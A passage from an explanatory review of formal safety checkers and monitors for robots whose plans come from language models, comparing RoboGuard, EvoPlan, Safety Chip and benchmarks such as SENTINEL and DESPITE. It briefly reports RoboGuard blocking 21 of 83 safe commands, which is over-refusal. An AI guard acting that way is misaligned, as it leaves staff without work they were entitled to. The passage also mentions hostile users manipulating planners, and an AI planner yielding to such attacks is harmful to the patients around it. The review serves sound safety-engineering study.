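The extra detail in STL makes general guarantees harder to obtain. According to Tumova and colleagues, verification and synthesis are generally decidable for LTL, which means that an algorithm can settle every case, but generally undecidable for STL. Evaluating an STL formula on a single planned or recorded trajectory is still easy, so systems that use STL often check one trajectory without proving that all possible trajectories satisfy the formula.

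Ravichandran and colleagues accept that LTL may be unsuitable when a robot's dynamics are critical to safety. They suggest that RoboGuard could use another formal language in such cases.

### EvoPlan's measured traces

After checking the planned waypoints, EvoPlan checks its STL formula on the trace the robot measures as it moves. This second check can detect a person who wasn't there when the robot set off.

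Nobody wrote the formula by hand. Nukapotula and colleagues started with recordings of people steering robots along pavements. All the recordings showed acceptable behaviour, so they made altered copies in which the robot drove too fast or crowded people, for example. A language model then proposed formulas, and a program gave each formula Φ the score

average of ρ on the recordings − λ₁ · average of max(0, ρ) on the altered copies − λ₂ · complexity of Φ,

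where ρ is the robustness and the two constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. The best formula accepts most of the recordings, rejects many of the altered copies and is short enough to read. It has 17 clauses, which include a top speed of 2.6 metres per second, a distance of at least 0.5 metres from pedestrians and a time to collision with a pedestrian of at least 0.42 seconds.

If the measured trace violates the formula, EvoPlan can respond in two ways. The fast response enlarges the blocked area around the person on the map and resends the navigation goal. The slow response records that the route is blocked and requests a new plan from the planner.

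Nukapotula and colleagues say their guarantees are relative to this formula. Checking the waypoints can keep a bad movement from starting, but it can't ensure that the measured trace satisfies the formula. In five simulated factory missions with 9 to 15 pedestrians, the closest approaches were 0.55, 0.40, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.37 metres. If the results table and the formula measure distance the same way, three of the five missions broke the half-metre clause. The mission with the 0.05-metre approach ended in a collision because the crowd left no permitted route that the planner could find in time.

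The formula doesn't cover every harm either, so a robot could satisfy it and still bump into someone. Nukapotula and colleagues tested it on 1,696 contacts between simulated robots and people, and it flagged 51.8% of them. It also raised false alarms in 22.3% of 2,599 periods without contact.

Even so, the formula prevented many collisions. In another test, a program used it to veto actions by two navigation policies in 1,839 simulated episodes. The share of episodes that ended in a collision fell from 38.1% to 18.5% for one policy and from 30.1% to 5.2% for the other. The policies' success rates changed by at most about one percentage point.

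The trials on a physical robot don't test this formula, because a simpler monitor with a minimum distance of 1 metre triggered the new plans. When someone came too close, the system resent the navigation goal after a median of 0.22 seconds, while a new plan took a median of 18 seconds. At the closest approach, the person was 2.5 centimetres from the robot by the monitor's measure, but they didn't touch. The monitor detected the violation but could not stop the person from stepping into the robot's path.

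### Adding up the risks

The conditional sentence can also give a rough bound on the risk. A harm that the rules should prevent can occur only if at least one of the six conditions fails. If condition *i* fails on a delivery with probability *pᵢ*, then

P(harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆.

This holds even if the failures are related. The figures in the next table are invented to show how the calculation works.

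| What goes wrong | Probability per delivery | How a hospital could estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules omit a relevant harm. | 0.5% | incident reports, hazard reviews |
| A formula has the wrong meaning. | 0.2% | independent review by experts |
| A label is wrong. | 2% | tests on labelled images from the building |
| An action lacks its modelled effect. | 1% | repeated trials of each skill |
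| The motion departs from the plan. | 0.3% | navigation logs |
| The checker gives the wrong verdict. | 0.001% | comparison with a second checker |
| **Sum** | **4.001%** | |

Wrong labels account for half of the total. If the hospital halves that error rate, the bound falls to 3.001%. Using a perfect checker instead would lower the bound only to 4.000%.

The true chance that something goes wrong in this example is between 2%, if all the other failures coincide with label errors, and 4.001%, if no two failures coincide. If the failures are independent, it is 3.95%. The chance of harm is lower still, because a wrong label often has no consequences.

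The average does not show how failures are spread over time. Glare on the lens may spoil one delivery, but a wrong formula stays wrong until someone corrects it. A hospital with a 0.2% chance of a wrong formula will probably never have one, but if it does, the error can affect every delivery the rule applies to.

The checker's figure also needs scrutiny. RoboGuard builds its automata with Spot, an established software library, so errors are more likely in the code and reasoning around Spot, such as using an infinite-trace automaton for finite plans.

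### Proofs, statistics and tests

The source of the figures in the table matters as much as their size. Kim and colleagues distinguish between formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence in research on robot safety.

A proof about a model covers every case in the model and needs no data. If a checker has shown that a plan never takes the robot into the operating room on the map, a thousand more runs on the same map would add nothing. But the proof doesn't show how often the map is wrong.

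A statistical guarantee, such as the conformal threshold for a clear corridor, comes from data. It limits an average error rate, and only for new cases drawn from the same distribution as that data.

A test result records what happened in particular trials, so the hospital has to convert it into an upper bound on the probability of failure before putting it in the table. Small tests give weak bounds. If the hospital's only evidence about motion were 35 trials without a failure, as many trials as RoboGuard had on the robot, the entry would be 8.2% at the 95% confidence level, and motion would account for most of the sum. To support a figure of 0.3%, the hospital would need about 1,000 independent trials without a failure.

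A program that passes tests in a simulator may still fail on the robot. Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether each program that passes in simulation also passes on the robot.

### Does the word "guarantee" mislead?

Conditional guarantees make the cause of a failure easier to find. If a robot enters the operating room after its plan passed, engineers can replay the recorded trace through the automaton. If the automaton rejects the trace, the formula was right, and the fault is in the predicted route, the motion or the checker. If it accepts the trace, they can look for a wrong label or a wrong formula. Ravichandran and colleagues reasoned this way when they traced RoboGuard's remaining failures to its formulas.

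People can also inspect the rules, which they couldn't do if the limits were stored only in a neural network's weights. For example, a safety officer can read EvoPlan's 17 clauses and object that half a metre is too close for a patient on crutches.

The objection to the word "guarantee" is that readers tend to overlook the conditions. People usually take a guarantee to be a promise about the product, so a ward manager who hears that a robot has "safety guarantees" will probably expect it not to hit anyone. Nukapotula and colleagues put "Spatio-Temporal Guarantees" in their title and report a collision with a person in one of five missions. Both are accurate, because the guarantee is only that the plan satisfies a formula.

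The word can also draw attention to the wrong part of the system. In the illustrative table, the part with the proof contributes the least risk. Kim and colleagues likewise warn that making one layer safer does not guarantee that the whole system is safe, and that a valid plan can still lead to unsafe actions.

This is a good reason to describe these systems differently, but not to stop using them. Staff can check a claim like "The plan satisfies rules 1 to 3 on this morning's map" and are more likely to ask what it doesn't cover, whereas "The robot is guaranteed safe" is too vague to check.

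### What ISO 61508 would demand

Yang and colleagues mention a functional safety standard, which they call ISO 61508, as a goal for systems like Safety Chip. They write that their system's way of expressing safety constraints could in principle meet the standard, but that actually meeting it is beyond the scope of their work. They also say that the standard is why a person who knows LTL has to verify each formula.

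The standard is usually called IEC 61508, after its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, and isn't specific to robots. Kim and colleagues name ISO 10218 as a standard for industrial robots.

IEC 61508 applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the brakes or motors. Developers have to analyse the hazards, decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and document how they designed, tested and changed it. A verified formula would be one part of this documentation, which would also have to cover the camera that supplies the labels, the computer that runs the automaton and the mechanism that stops the robot.

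In Safety Chip, experts approve the formulas before the robot starts, so a developer could argue that the language model lies outside the safety function and that the monitor can always overrule it. RoboGuard's second language model writes new formulas while the robot is working, which makes that model part of the safety function. The developer would probably need evidence that it almost never omits a necessary rule.

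The standard also requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for a safety function in continuous use, even at the lowest of its four integrity levels. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of continuous operation without a dangerous failure.

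## How good is the evidence, and do newer models still need the check?

The published tests of plan checkers total far less than 300,000 hours. They consist mostly of simulated tasks and a few dozen runs on real robots, and each research group used its own scoring method.

### One plan, several scores

Suppose a nurse asks the hospital robot to deliver medicine to the ward, and the planner writes "go to disinfection station, disinfect, stop". This plan follows the hospital's first three rules but never delivers the medicine.

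The table shows how this plan scores on the measures used in Safety Chip, SELP and RoboGuard, and on those of two newer benchmarks, SafePlan-Bench and DESPITE. SafePlan-Bench comes from *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025), and DESPITE from *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026).

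| Measure | What it counts | Score of this plan |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip, safety rate | runs that never break a rule | safe |
| SELP, safe plans | plans that satisfy the rules and complete the task | not safe |
| RoboGuard, attack success | harmful requests carried out | not counted, because the request is harmless |
| SafePlan-Bench, safety among completed tasks | safe plans among those that complete the task | left out |
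| DESPITE, safety | plans that reach the goal without danger | not safe |
| DESPITE, safety intention | plans that trigger no danger, whether or not they work | safe |

If the user had asked the robot to run over a patient in the ward, RoboGuard's measure would count the same plan as a successful defence.

A ranking of models by safety alone can reverse when the measure also requires finishing the task. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that read camera images on long tasks in a simulated home. Gemma-3-27B was safe in 87.6% of attempts but finished the task in 4.8% and finished it safely in only 1.8%. GPT-5 was safe in 41.4% of attempts and finished the task safely in 30.8%.

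The order of the checks also affects the reported violation rate. The verifier Xu and colleagues used for SLoSa checks for broken rules only if every action in the plan is possible. GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate of 0.5% means one plan in 200, but only 54 of the 200 reached the rule check.

Dantas and colleagues' main measure is the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. An agent gets no credit for doing nothing, but scores still depend heavily on the test. With the rules in the prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 86.9% in one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5% in SLoSa's. GPT-5.5 only had to give milestones, and a program searched for the actions between them, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had to give every action without intermediate reasoning.

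The same problem affects the checkers. Safety Chip was safe in 100% of runs in its developers' tests, but in 84.4% of SELP's drone tasks, where a plan counted as safe only if it also completed the task. Neither figure shows how Safety Chip would compare with RoboGuard.

### What the studies have in common

Most of the rules in these tests suit temporal logic. The rules in SLoSa follow four patterns: do one thing before another, pass through a safe intermediate state, never use a certain resource, or visit an inspection point. Zhan and colleagues left out rules with time limits because current household simulators can't time events accurately enough. A rule such as "don't startle the patients" would fit neither set of rules.

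The planner also tends to receive a complete list of objects with little clutter. Zhan and colleagues removed objects that neither mattered for safety nor changed during the task. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of clutter by adding 2 to 64 irrelevant actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks. Averaged over seven models, the share of safe plans fell by 18.6 percentage points. GPT-5-mini still reached the goal almost every time, but its share of safe plans fell by 22.9 points.

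Physical trials are rare because each one takes robot time. Safety Chip was tested on a real robot with two tasks, and RoboGuard with 35 harmful requests. Xu and colleagues ran 30 trials per planner with one arm at one workstation, and Zhan and colleagues tried a single microwave task. Li and colleagues' survey of programs for the physical world lists five things that reports rarely state: the cost of testing, the variation between runs, whether the agent can see the judge, how often the judge is wrong, and how well simulation predicts reality.

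Developers also tend to choose the tasks they test their own systems on. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), for example, reports that a logic-based checker reduced hazardous actions to 0% on a new set of household tasks. If the checker's rules also defined which actions counted as hazardous, that figure has the same weakness as Safety Chip's 100%.

No one seems to have independently replicated the Safety Chip, SELP or RoboGuard experiments. Rival developers have run all three systems, but only for comparison on their own tasks. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and found that 14 had clear methods but narrow tests and no independent replication, while another 12 had a high risk of bias. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims.

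### Can current models keep the rules they are given?

Newer models have since replaced those used in the early comparisons, which were GPT-4 for Safety Chip, Llama 2 for SELP and GPT-4o for RoboGuard. At the end of that period, *SafeAgentBench* (2024) concluded that a better language model improved planning but made little difference to safety awareness. According to Zhan and colleagues, the benchmark's best agent refused only 5% of the 450 hazardous tasks, out of 750 tasks in total.

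Zhan and colleagues have since extended SENTINEL to newer models. Its tests measure whether a model keeps a written rule during a harmless task, which is a different ability from refusing a dangerous request. The team put LTL rules in the prompt for 91 long household tasks and collected five plans for each. They then tested execution on 211 tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator that models positions and distances.

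| Model | Plans both safe and successful | Executions both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.6% | 11.1% |

GPT-5.5 produced plans without violations in 89.9% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 91.9%, which leaves about 8 to 10% of plans for a checker to catch. Some of these failures may come from the test itself. One published prompt requires the oven to be on at the end of the task, but a rule requires any oven that is on to be turned off eventually. No plan can satisfy both on a finite trace.

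The two columns come from different tasks in different simulators, so the drop between them doesn't measure the effect of execution alone. But a check of the plan would have missed many of the violations in the second test. In 20 tasks, GPT-5 had to carry a lit candle to a shelf or counter, and none of its 100 attempts was both safe and successful. In one attempt, the controller moved the flame past a towel. The plan "pick up the candle, go to the shelf, put it down" doesn't mention a towel, so only a monitor that tracks the robot's movement could have caught this.

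Stating the rules doesn't always help either. For four older models, it raised the share of safe and successful plans by 4 to 11 percentage points. During execution, it raised GPT-5's safe success rate from 22.9% to 30.8% but lowered the rates of the other three models. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 19.6% to 11.1%, mainly because the model finished fewer tasks.

SLoSa's results are more favourable to current models if we count only plans the robot could carry out. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's 54 executable plans broke a rule, and none of Claude Sonnet 5's 69 did. These models seem to follow simple stated rules most of the time. However, the executable plans were probably the easier ones, and even with no violations in 69 plans, the true violation rate could still be about 4%.

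In a further experiment, Zhan and colleagues tested most directly whether a current model benefits from a formal check. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 up to three rounds to improve its behaviour, with feedback from either SENTINEL's checker or a second copy of Opus 4.7 acting as judge.

| Reported gain | Feedback from the formal checker | Feedback from the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 11.3% | 12.3% |
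| Safety | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Both | 14.6% | 8.5% |

The language-model judge recognised 95% of the safe executions but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either calling them safe or blaming the wrong step. The formal checker had an advantage, because its feedback came from the same kind of rules that decided the final score. Even so, the experiment suggests that a strong model is a poor substitute for an algorithm when the rules are already written down. If the gains are percentage points, Opus 4.7 failed to finish safely in over 40% of attempts even with the checker's help.

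### Hazards nobody mentioned

DESPITE gives the model no safety rules. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. The description mentions the child but doesn't call the table dangerous, and the model has to work out that the knife belongs in a closed drawer. Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 such tasks.

Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of the tasks but produced a dangerous one for 28.7%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, yet almost one in five of its working plans was dangerous, as were about half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

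Zhang and colleagues found that a simple product describes these results well:

share of safe, working plans ≈ share of working plans × share of plans that avoid danger

The last factor is the safety intention from the first table. For Gemini 3 Pro, the product is 0.996 × 0.716 ≈ 0.71. Among 18 open-weight models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share of working plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but the share that avoided danger ranged only from 38% to 57%. Larger models therefore looked safer mainly because more of their plans worked. Three proprietary reasoning models reached 71% to 81% on danger avoidance, but reasoning alone doesn't explain their lead, since open-weight reasoning models stayed below 57%.

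These rates overstate how often the models fail on ordinary tasks, because Zhang and colleagues selected the 1,044 tasks for their difficulty from a pool of 12,279. Some of the benchmark's answers are also debatable. In one task, spraying cleaner directly onto a television is marked as safer than pouring it onto a rag, although television makers commonly advise against spraying the screen.

In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) tested conditions between no rules and exact formulas. Their 243 household tasks average about 22 steps and 12 possible hazards each, such as a metal spoon in the microwave. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed safely.

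| Model | No guidance | General safety guidelines | Guidelines, safe examples and self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.8% | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9% | 44.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1% | 43.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.6% | 16.9% | 30.6% |

Qwen3-32B identified 91.8% of unsafe actions when Farag and colleagues asked about them one at a time, but it rarely applied that ability throughout a long plan, so failing to recognise hazards is only part of the problem. The latest models may do better. Even Gemini 3 Pro was no longer new when *CAPSafe* appeared in October 2026, since Zhang and colleagues had tested a preview of it in November 2025.

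A monitor can easily catch some of these hazards once someone has written a rule about them. In 62% of the tasks that Gemini 3 Pro finished unsafely after self-review, the hazard was something it left behind, such as an appliance still on. With a rule like `G (stove_on → F ¬stove_on)`, a monitor would reject "stop" until the stove is off.

### Is the check still worth its cost?

If models keep improving, a checker will find fewer violations to block, but the hospital will still have the burden of running it. The checking algorithm adds little delay. SENTINEL's checker took about a quarter of a second for 100 rules and one second for 500. Most of the delay comes from asking the language model for a new plan. On a small computer that fits on a robot, SLoSa's models typically took 16 to 22 seconds per plan, so each rejection adds about that much delay.

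Training the planner reduces token use, as in SafeGen-LLM's tests. For SLoSa's 8-billion-parameter model, training cut the average from about 5,200 tokens per task to about 1,800.

The other drawbacks are harder to reduce. A guard can block useful work, as RoboGuard did with 21 of 83 safe commands in SafeGate's tests. Writing the rules also takes expert time. For SENTINEL, two people labelled the hazards of each kind of object, and four specialists wrote the general formulas. A hospital would have to do similar work and repeat part of it whenever its rules or equipment changed.

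Letting the language model write the formulas saves people the work, but it may introduce more errors than the check removes. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, 91.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's plans followed the rules, but only 76.4% of its formulas had the right meaning. Newer models weren't always better at writing formulas; the older Claude Sonnet 4 got 82.1% right.

Rare failures are the first reason to keep the check. If a model breaks a stated rule in one plan out of 1,000, a hospital whose robots carry out 500 plans a day would have a violation every two days on average. The published tests are too small to detect a rate that low. Zhan and colleagues tested 455 plans per model, which at best could have ruled out rates above about 0.7%.

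Long plans make the problem worse. With self-review, Gemini 3 Pro avoided every hazard in 84.8% of the *CAPSafe* tasks. If each task had 12 hazards and the errors were independent, the model would have avoided each one 98.6% of the time. At that rate, it would avoid every hazard in a 36-hazard task only 61% of the time.

Another language model could check plans without formulas, but it would also reject some safe actions. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions in *CAPSafe* and wrongly rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. Farag and colleagues chose those actions to be diverse, so the false rejection rate may be lower for routine steps. But a checker that rejected even 2% of safe steps would stop about a third of safe 20-step plans.

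Hostile users are another reason to keep a separate check, although there is little evidence about how current models respond to them. SENTINEL, DESPITE, *CAPSafe* and SLoSa all tested models planning for users who meant no harm, and RoboGuard's attack tests used GPT-4o, an older model. Better training may make newer planners harder to manipulate, but a prompt cannot change an automaton whose formula was fixed beforehand.

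Whether the check is worthwhile therefore depends on the rule. A ban on entering the operating room is worth checking even if the planner almost never breaks it, because the rule is short and permanent, an expert can easily verify it once, and each check takes a fraction of a second. The benefit is much less certain when a model writes new formulas for every scene, because a mistake in a formula may be more likely than the violation it is supposed to prevent.
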